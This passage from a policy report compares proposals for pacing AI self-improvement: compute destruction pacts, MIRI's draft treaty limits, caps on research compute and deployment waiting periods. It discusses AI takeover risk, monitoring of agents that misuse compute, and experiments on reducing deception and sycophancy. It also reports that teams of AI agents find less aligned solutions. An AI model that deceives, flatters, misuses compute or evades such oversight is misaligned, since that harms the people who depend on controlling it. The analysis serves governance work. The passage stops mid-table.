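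No schedule helps if the agreement collapses, because the chips and methods still exist. *AI 2040* therefore includes what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country builds its new data centres where the other can seize or destroy them without attacking its home territory, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. If the deal breaks down, both sides lose the chips they have added since signing it, so any race restarts from roughly the stock they had then.

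Forethought doubts that threatening to disable or destroy a cheat's data centres would work. If the whole race takes two weeks, detecting a violation even a few days late could be too late. The cheat could copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres, and it might also defend the sites or secretly disable the shutdown codes. Even with perfect detection, the victim might not act. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by discouraging a strike, but here it would discourage the victim from carrying out the punishment. The victim would also have to destroy more over time, because the cheat could quickly rebuild if its chip factories and robot-run industry survived.

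The doubt about willingness is the hardest to answer. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows, but that requires the trust in AI that the slowdown is supposed to give people time to establish. The AI Futures Project considers the mechanism less important for a slowdown within one country, which would probably be shorter and leave less time for chips to accumulate.

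Forethought leans towards preventing the stockpile instead, by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* thinks a similar plan could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. However, software methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and this approach may lead to neuralese sooner. Its advantage is that a regulator can lift a chip freeze more easily than it can undo a stockpile, which would require persuading owners to destroy their chips.

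### A slow loop now or a rush later

The risk of a sudden jump in capability is a serious argument against strict limits. Slow self-improvement under close watch may be safer than two years without progress followed by two years' worth at once. AI Impacts considers extra time most valuable when AI is close to becoming dangerous, because researchers then have powerful models to study and governments can see more clearly what they face. The AI Futures Project objects for similar reasons to holding research compute at a constant percentage, because most of the added time would come while capabilities are still relatively low. It would prefer the greatest slowdown to come when AI is already doing much of the research.

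The argument holds only if the monitoring is good enough and someone can stop the process quickly. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. If they can't do that, going slowly will delay an accident but not prevent it.

Waiting also has risks, because people continue to face other dangers that safe, advanced AI might reduce. Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

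Such calculations depend on an estimate of what self-improvement would lead to, and Conitzer argues that nobody has a clear framework for estimating this. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. AI might become a far stronger version of today's systems that still works mostly through computers. It might run factories and robots but reason in ways people can understand. Or it might think in terms so foreign that people could not give useful answers if it consulted them.

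He doesn't know how anyone could show which of these to expect. He thinks leaving alignment to AI wouldn't avoid the problem, because people would still have to do one last piece of alignment research, building the AI that does the rest, without knowing which dangers to prepare for. Better computer security would help against an AI that breaks into systems but would do little about one whose reasoning nobody can follow.

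## Deciding which AI research to restrict

To limit research as well as training runs, a regulator has to define which research the limit covers. This is harder than capping the number of operations in a training run, because almost everything an AI company does makes its models better or cheaper in some way. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate about slowing down. The answer depends partly on whether anyone can write a workable rule. Proposals so far would restrict research according to who does it, how well people oversee it, or what it is about.

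### Who does the research, and who oversees it

The simplest rule is "No AIs improving AIs", which staff of the campaign group ControlAI proposed in their 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. It would directly prevent the feedback loop, but taken literally it would also forbid a model from suggesting even one line of training code. Anthropic, whose models write most of its code, would have to rebuild its development operation. Human researchers could still find the same methods, though more slowly. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the rule, since finished code looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

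In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one critic suspected that the rule adds little protection and would be too unpopular to be worth including. The objection about protection is weaker now than in 2024, when AI did little AI research. Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop progress in algorithms.

In the same year, a group of international scientists proposed a less strict rule, under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who approves a month-long project once and an engineer who checks every change could both claim to have approved the work.

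Their own recommendations, which came out of a two-day workshop, do not ban any research. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse compute. By the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, the company should quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing its software.

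Clymer and colleagues count agents as automating "most" of the work when the company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies each person's output, the two losses are equal when AI doubles that output. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had far more than doubled theirs. These estimates are weak evidence, but the company may have passed this threshold while people still chose which problems to work on.

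The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a legislator could not copy them into law unchanged. But if someone enforced the demand for understanding, a company could adopt changes made by AI only as fast as its staff could understand them.

### The training limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for restricting research by subject comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think the current path to superintelligence threatens human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. A slowdown that permits some progress is milder but needs many of the same definitions.

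The treaty starts with limits on training:

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | No such runs, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Above 10²³, when further training a model that predates the treaty | No such runs |

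Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit below the 2025 frontier. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. They reason that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the limit should leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

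Owners could keep groups of chips outside monitored facilities, each up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore makes it impractical to break the training limit secretly, as long as dangerous models need that many operations.

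### Why its authors do not trust compute limits alone

If methods become three times as efficient each year, that protection soon disappears. To keep it constant, the regulator would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored groups from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

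Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regulator who sees a steady gain each year can lower the limits in time, but a jump may come without warning. And if an approach other than deep learning succeeded with far less computing power, the training limits would hardly affect it.

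Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, preventing superintelligence would require more onerous measures, which would also fail sooner.

This reasoning assumes that methods keep improving at their past rate and work on small groups of chips. If many gains appear only in large runs, as some evidence on software progress suggests, a compute limit would stay effective for longer. A regulator could then restrict fewer kinds of research, or start later, but would be taking a risk on an uncertain estimate.

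### What the draft forbids, who decides and who enforces it

The treaty restricts improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase model capabilities" towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop it. It also restricts research on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on designing or making better AI chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

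A new technical body would sort the restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Prohibited research would have to stop, and countries could not fund, teach, publish or host it.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that oversees the technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately change which research is restricted, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The rules would therefore be easier to tighten temporarily than to change permanently.

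Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and give people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in neighbouring fields, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The approved list of training methods would also help officials detect violations, because a monitored run that used a new method not on the list would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting a project.

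Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. AI agents weaken that argument. A company whose agents write the code and run the experiments needs fewer people, so inspectors have fewer people to interview and there are fewer potential whistleblowers. In August 2025, the researchers did not think existing models were obviously capable of advancing AI research much. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and would need more invasive measures to do it. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, models can probably now advance AI research that much.

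### Freedom, breadth and knowledge that is already out

Scher and colleagues agree with critics that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that compute limits alone would fail and point to precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The United States also restricted cryptography as if it were a weapon until 1996, which shows how a government can give up such controls. The researchers acknowledge that precedents show a measure is possible but don't show that it will work.

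Tracking researchers and their jobs could also help an authoritarian government. The draft's defenders reply that uncontrolled development is worse in this respect, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This will persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it is coming will see too little benefit in the treaty to justify the surveillance.

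Scher and colleagues hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI but concede that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field. Their definition also poses a more practical difficulty because it depends on results. A researcher who tries a new way of adjusting a model during training cannot know beforehand whether it will save 1% of the compute or 50%, and the draft gives no numbers for "significantly" or "dramatically". Honest companies could ask the draft's technical body about doubtful cases, but a dishonest company could still claim that it had expected a small gain.

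Nobody can withdraw the methods and models that are already public. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop today's AI scientists from thinking. The draft is mainly meant to prevent further steps. People could keep using published models but not extensively retrain them. Governments could begin by cutting off publication and funding, on the view that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international programme did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. These measures would affect a large company much more than a small group that quietly combines methods it already knows.

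The weakest reply is to the objection that some research needs few chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to work on an alternative kind of AI, and that checking for such work would take continual effort. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, partly because research on algorithms is hard to restrict verifiably. This is less of a problem for a slowdown of a few years, because small groups would have less time to make a breakthrough. They would also still lack the chips to exploit one, as long as powerful models need large training runs.

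### The same six cases under each rule

The results for *A Narrow Path* take its four words at face value.

| Activity | *A Narrow Path* | Clymer and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites chip code | Forbidden, if cheaper training counts as improvement | Allowed, if staff understand any effect on safety | Small savings allowed; work towards dramatic ones restricted |
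| AI filters training data | Forbidden | Allowed, with checks for sabotaged data | Approved filters allowed; new ones restricted if they raise capability significantly |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Forbidden, since one model improves another | Allowed, with protection against theft | Subject to the training limits; much more efficient methods restricted |
| Better tools around an unchanged model | Forbidden only if AI builds them | Allowed, with checks on how agents use compute | Unclear |
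| Cheaper inference | Forbidden only if AI finds the saving | Allowed, with the same checks | Unclear for software; more efficient chips restricted |
| AI-run alignment research | Forbidden, if it improves a model | Allowed, but people should normally judge the evidence | No general exemption; exceptions possible |

The two unclear results come from an inconsistency in the draft. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, and its restrictions mention training methods. But the accompanying notes also call for a ban on research into better inference algorithms.

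This gap is serious for a slowdown. Cheaper inference, better tools and distillation (which can produce a small model that does much of a large one's work) all give a company more AI labour from the same chips. But banning cheaper inference would be a poor solution because ordinary customers benefit from it too. A regulator would do better to limit how much compute companies' research agents use and let companies pass the savings on to customers.

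The approved list of methods is probably the most reusable part of the draft, because an inspector can check a company's training code against a list without predicting what research will lead to. However, the list controls only the use of methods in runs above 10²² operations. Companies could still discover new methods, which would add to the overhang. Classifying research as secret would not prevent that either, which is one reason to consider requiring companies to publish it instead.

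### Whether safety research can have an exemption

A slowdown is meant to give alignment research more time, so barring AI from that research could defeat the purpose. Carlsmith considers alignment work on real AI systems, including work done by AI, the key goal of restraint. He acknowledges the opposing view that such work might lead to capability breakthroughs and that the time should be used differently, for example to develop technologies that enhance human researchers. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI to solve alignment, because early systems may be too weak to do it and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. Yet their conditions for ending the halt include a strong alignment field with years of success, so even the treaty they propose must allow some alignment research.

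The best evidence of what AI can contribute comes from the August 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattering the user and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

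share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to work out a method. Together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents would cost about $130 over 6.4 hours,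 not counting the chips they train on. One person's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues stress that the contest was uneven. People could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The strongest researchers at frontier companies might also have done better. A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that they did not need expert guidance for this kind of task. But people had picked the failures and the benchmarks, and without those the agents would have had nothing to work towards.

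Little in this set-up is specific to safety. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks, the same agents would be doing capability research. A regulator deciding on exemptions would therefore have to look at what the agents are scored on and how their work affects the model's other abilities, rather than at the team's tools or department name.

Chen and colleagues checked those abilities only for losses, rejecting methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A slowdown would also need a check for gains, and theirs is too coarse for that. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it can miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. All ten of the reported methods passed, although instruction-following fell under every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check could miss a gain of that size just as easily. The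 margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it from 12 points to 3 would take 16 times as many, or about 3,200 instead of 200.

Even a precise test would not settle every case, because some safety improvements are also capability improvements. The ten failures include inventing unsupported claims, hiding uncertainty and exploiting a flawed score. A model that stops doing these things is both safer and a better research assistant. Teaching a model to protect private information probably does much less for AI research. Safety training can also require capability training. The safety loop of Zheng and colleagues can mix mathematics problems and other general tasks into its data so that the model keeps its existing skills. Under a strict ban on such data, the safer model could lose so much skill that nobody would want to use it.

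Anthropic's test on a frontier model suggests a narrower exemption. In that test, Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 but could not invent training methods. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. Research limited to creating data to fix named failures gives a company less to reuse in building a more capable model. A regulator could make this limit a condition of the exemption, and could also require companies to register each method before they see the results, as the agents in the main experiments did. In those experiments, an AI monitor also read the code to check that it matched the description and did not copy a stronger model's answers.

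An exemption would still need close supervision, because the automated researchers worked in teams, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. The exemption would also not cover open-ended research that has no benchmark, such as work on why models behave as they do. Such work could give a company ideas for better training, and no test of the model would reveal them, because at first they would exist only in the researchers' heads and notes.

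## Limiting the compute that companies may spend on AI research

A limit on research compute requires fewer judgements about individual projects than a rule that sorts research by subject, because the regulator sets a total and the company decides which experiments to use it on. Sorting by subject requires someone to judge thousands of projects, many of which improve both safety and capability.

### Single runs and the whole research budget

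A cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run limits the size of each run but not the total compute a company can use for research. A company with a million chips, each as powerful as an H100, would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over a day at full speed, so it could complete about 300 runs of the largest permitted size every year. It could use them to compare training methods, or use the same compute for many thousands of smaller experiments and the AI agents that design them.

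Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations and how much hardware each had taken to develop. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. This applies to compute limits in general, but it counts most against limits on the size of each project, since a company can run any number of small ones. A limit on the company's total research compute makes it choose among them. That total also has to cover ideas that fail, which Barnett's catalogue of successful methods leaves out. He finds that the compute needed for the innovations that took significant resources doubles each year. If that continued, a fixed compute budget would be enough for only an eighth as many of them after three years.

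A limit on total research compute also reduces the number of AI agents a company can run as researchers. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute gives a developer both more AI researchers and more parallel experiments. A company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute keeps all its human staff, but if it cuts all uses of compute equally, it can run only a tenth as many agents until it makes them more efficient.

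### A stopgap, then minimum shares

The AI Futures Project published the best-known version of this idea in August 2026, a week after the employees' letter on pacing. It begins with a stopgap, in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The group thinks the US government could require this with almost no preparation. Auditors wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of research, because companies couldn't run any research on their chips. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September came close to this stopgap for its frontier models, though the company kept running security tests.

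The next stage lets some research resume. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or that outside nonprofits carry out on compute it donates. At most 5% would remain for capability work. The percentages are examples, and the group expects a regulator to adjust them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for a company under no limit. The company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. It also trains on the results of about a tenth of that customer use, so 66% of its compute advances capability. For a company with a million chips, that is 660,000 chips. The minimums would reduce this to 50,000, a 13-fold cut.

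That figure assumes that the safety research never helps anyone build a more capable model. The AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that it helps as much as putting another 5% of the company's compute into capability research would. The company then has the equivalent of 100,000 chips for capability research, so the cut is less than sevenfold. By the formula behind the group's estimate for a tenfold cut, progress would be about four times slower than at a company that only froze its compute. The 5% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. In the example, it means that five chips used for safety research advance capability as much as one chip used for capability research. If it took only two safety chips to match one capability chip, the company would have the equivalent of 175,000 chips for capability research.

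The rule should also define the percentages as shares of the compute in use, rather than of all a company's chips. In Larsen and Dean's breakdown, 7% of the compute is idle at any time because of spares, downtime and new machines that haven't started work. A company could not devote 70% and 25% of all its chips to the two required uses, since those shares and the idle 7% add up to 102%.

Most of the compute would move to customers, whose share would grow from 190,000 chips to about 700,000. The company would have to find buyers for more than three times as much service, probably by cutting prices. This makes the limit easier to defend politically than a plain cut, because the public gets more use out of existing models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favours a similar shift of resources, but only if automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then move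 compute and talent towards running models and building applications, among other goals. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who presented this plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They want any measure to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and, ideally, to speed it up, as moving compute to customers does.

### Making companies publish what they find

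If companies must spend a set share of their compute on safety research, they have a reason to relabel other research as safety. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could win a dispute over what counts, since the company knows far more about its own work and most projects mix safety with capability. It would instead have auditors check that the company has published the work. A company that used its safety compute to look for a better training method would then have to publish what it found, and its competitors would benefit without using their own compute.

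Requiring companies to publish the methods they find deters research meant to win a lead, but it does less to deter research that pays for itself. Suppose a method costs $10 million to find and would save the company $30 million in running costs. The company still comes out $20 million ahead after publishing it, unless competition forces all companies to pass the savings on to customers. The company with the most chips would also gain the most from any public method, so it would be the least reluctant to pay for the research.

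Publication can also increase the leak. Suppose three companies of equal size each publish safety work that advances capability as much as 5% of their compute would. Each company can use the results of all three, so if none of the work were duplicated, each would gain the equivalent of 150,000 chips from safety work instead of 50,000. Some duplication is certain, so the true gain would be lower, but a regulator should still measure the leak across the industry rather than company by company.

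The group suggests introducing the requirement in steps:

- The safety minimum starts at about 5% of compute, low enough that the regulator could accept the outcome even if all of it went to capability research in practice.
- Companies publish all results from that compute and all the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Safety researchers can ask outside auditors, who see the full records, for further redactions, but the auditors must make sure that any progress in capability becomes public.
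- The regulator adjusts the rules until they produce safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raises the minimum towards 25%.

The exceptions exist because full publication could make the research less useful. If everything a safety team uses becomes public, the company will keep its production code and best methods away from that team, which would then study models unlike the ones that matter most. The AI Futures Project considers keeping the research private a competitive alternative. Auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would protect the company's secrets, but it would require the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

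*AI 2040*, the group's scenario for an international deal, goes further and makes all AI research public. Because companies can't keep any method to themselves, they have less reason to look for dangerous ones and little to gain from disguising capability research as something else. Outsiders can also see what each company is working on, and more people can join the discussion of safety. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted takes nearly the opposite approach and would forbid anyone to publish the research it prohibits, which keeps dangerous methods from spreading.

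The drawback is that published methods reach everyone, including developers outside the deal and small projects that nobody monitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They follow in several ways, including training on American models' outputs and reusing methods that American companies have proven. Publishing every method would make that reuse much easier. For this reason the AI Futures Project thinks full publication suits an agreement between the two countries better than a slowdown in the United States alone, although much depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. Such an agreement may be a long way off. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the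 plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

### The later proposal for a cap on capability research

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a simpler limit. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies move compute out of capability research until that research uses no more than a fixed share of the total. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think the cap would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

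For the company with a million chips, a 15% cap would leave 150,000 for capability research, less than a quarter of what it used before. The company could divide the rest as it liked between customers, safety and monitoring. In an example with a 20% cap, customers get 51% of the compute, which is below the August proposal's 70% minimum.

The limit's effect depends on what counts as capability research, which is defined broadly as any work that improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents to help with any of these. Larsen and Dean concede that the line is hard to draw, but argue that its exact position doesn't matter much as long as companies can't gain a large capability benefit from work that falls outside the definition.

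A broad definition stops companies from avoiding the cap by labelling capability research as safety research, but it could also reduce real safety research. If teaching a model to admit uncertainty also makes it a better research assistant, that work has to compete with pure capability research for the same 15%, and it would probably lose. A regulator could prevent this by combining the cap with a small minimum amount of compute for safety work, counted separately.

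The proposal would require much less publication. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version on the proposal's website, suggest a public report that could appear every two weeks. It would show the overall split of compute and describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. A disguised project that used a tenth of the compute outside capability research would have a 96% chance of appearing in any one report (1 − 0.9³⁰). One that used a hundredth would have a 26% chance, but would almost certainly appear within a year. A short description reveals less about the company's methods than published code does, but it is also easier to falsify.

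*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defends limits like this one, arguing that a slowdown works much better if it slows software progress than if it only delays training runs. Delays alone build up an overhang of unused methods, which others could steal in the meantime. A cap on capability research slows the growth of that overhang.

The main alternative to a cap on research compute is a waiting period before new models may be used for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. They think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it. Amodei would prefer to block models that reach certain capabilities without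 matching safety measures, and Lifland disagrees with him about which approach is more promising.

### Percentages, fixed amounts and taxes

A percentage limit allows a company to use more chips for AI research whenever it buys more chips. The table assumes that the company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips. Before any limit, the company used 660,000 chips to advance capability.

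| Limit | Equivalent chips for capability research at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 25% minimums, no leak | 50,000 | 165,000 | 545,000 |
| 70% and 25% minimums, 5% leak | 100,000 | 330,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 15% cap | 150,000 | 495,000 | 1,630,000 |
| Fixed limit of 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Under the 15% cap, the company's research compute returns to its pre-cap level after about 15 months. The company still has less than it would have had without a limit, so the cap continues to slow its research, but only compared with the even greater speedup that would have happened otherwise. The required shift of compute to customers could weaken the cap further, because if the company sells three times as much service at a good price, it will have more money to buy chips.

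Growth at that rate isn't guaranteed. Under the August minimums, a company that wants one more chip for capability research has to acquire 20 and find customers for at least 14 of them. Once demand runs short, the chips without customers earn nothing, and expansion becomes expensive.

A fixed limit avoids the problem, but it needs a standard unit, such as H100 equivalents, because new chips do more work than old ones. It also affects companies differently. If every company may use 50,000 chips, a company with a million loses most of its research, while one with 60,000 loses little. That would let smaller companies catch up, but it would also give large companies a reason to split in two and claim two allowances. A percentage limit removes the incentive to split but preserves the lead of whichever company has the most chips. A regulator could combine the two by giving each company a fixed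 allowance based on its compute on a date before the rule was announced.

Even a fixed limit on research compute becomes less restrictive as software improves, because the same chips can run more agents. This should happen more slowly than under a cap on training runs alone, because the limit also slows the research that makes software more efficient. The regulator would still have to lower the limit over time.

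Taxes are another option. The AI Futures Project lists them among possible mechanisms but doesn't recommend a particular one. A regulator could combine a hard cap with a progressive tax, so that each further block of research compute costs more. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 a year to own and run. Suppose also that a company's first 10,000 research chips are tax-free, the next 20,000 are taxed at 100% and the last 20,000 at 500%, with a hard cap at 50,000. A company at the cap would pay $2.4 billion a year in tax, and each of its last 20,000 chips would cost $120,000 a year.

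The tax gives companies a reason to stay below the cap and to drop their least promising experiments first. The revenue could also fund inspections. A tax alone would be a weak limit, since Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026 and would probably pay $2.4 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The cap guarantees a maximum even if the regulator sets the tax too low. If the regulator sets the cap too high, the tax still discourages some research. The tax is no easier to enforce than the cap, because both depend on the same measurement of research compute.

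### What companies could still do

Some sources of progress need no research compute during the slowdown, such as training data that a company stored before it began. A regulator can limit such stockpiling by announcing the compute limit shortly before it takes effect, or by counting later use of stored data against the allowance. Human researchers can also keep looking for ways to run models with less compute. They work more slowly without experiments, but any improvement they find by thinking or reading published papers lets a company do more with the chips it is permitted to use.

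Customers also provide material for training, though less obviously. Millions of people give a model varied tasks and show where it fails by correcting or accepting its answers. If the company trains on those exchanges, compute that officially serves customers also improves the next model. The August proposal would therefore forbid training on customer data. The November proposal would permit it but count the customer compute that feeds into training as capability research. A company could also disguise research as service by having an outside firm generate training material with its models and then buying the results. To prevent this, the August proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data.

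Some customers are AI developers. Lifland warns that a company barred from using its own agents for research could buy the same help from a competitor's model, and the competitor could do the same. Both would count this work as serving customers. If a regulator covers only the frontier companies, cheap service could also speed up research at companies outside the rule. The limit would still slow the leaders, but the regulator should count research help a company buys from others against its allowance.

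The last weakness is that a limit may delay the early stages of progress more than the later ones. Suppose that AI would normally take 24 months to fully automate software engineering and then 6 months to surpass the best human experts. A limit that slows progress to a quarter of its normal speed throughout would add 72 months to the first period but only 18 to the second, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, because a company that relies mostly on AI researchers loses more when it loses compute. A regulator could also reduce the imbalance by tightening the limit as models improve.

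Waiting until AI fully automates software engineering would put all the added time in the second period. But by the time people agree that this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous points, or the government may have changed its mind. The group's members disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but they all support starting with a moderate trial. They think that, of the measures a government could try, a safety minimum of 5 to 20% would bring the most direct benefit. A trial would also help work out the rules on what companies must publish.

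## Making new models wait before they may do AI research

Under a waiting period, a company that finishes training a new frontier model has to keep using older ones for AI research until a set time has passed. Cutting the company's research compute doesn't have the same effect, because the company can still run its newest model on its remaining chips. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps self-improvement from accelerating out of control. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

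### From 14 days to nine months

Anthropic itself adopted the shortest version in November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

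Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could increase it substantially. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months after a model finishes training before it could do AI research or assist with it.

On the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo distinguish such a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, the models allowed to do AI research improve over time but stay a fixed number of months behind the newest. A freeze instead bars every model above a capability level chosen by the regulator from doing AI research, however old the model is.

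### Why strong self-improvement makes the wait matter more

Suppose a company's current model needs six months to develop a successor, and each new model develops the next in half the time. Without a waiting period, the first four successors arrive in months 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25.

With a three-month wait, the first successor still arrives in month 6, but the original model has to continue the research until month 9. By then, it has done half the work on the second successor. The first successor takes over and does the other half in 1.5 months, so the second successor arrives in month 10.5. The first successor then builds the third in three months, by month 13.5. The second successor finishes its own wait that month and builds the fourth in 1.5 months, by month 15.

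The table compares this with a weaker loop, in which each model shortens the time for the next by only 10%.

| | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
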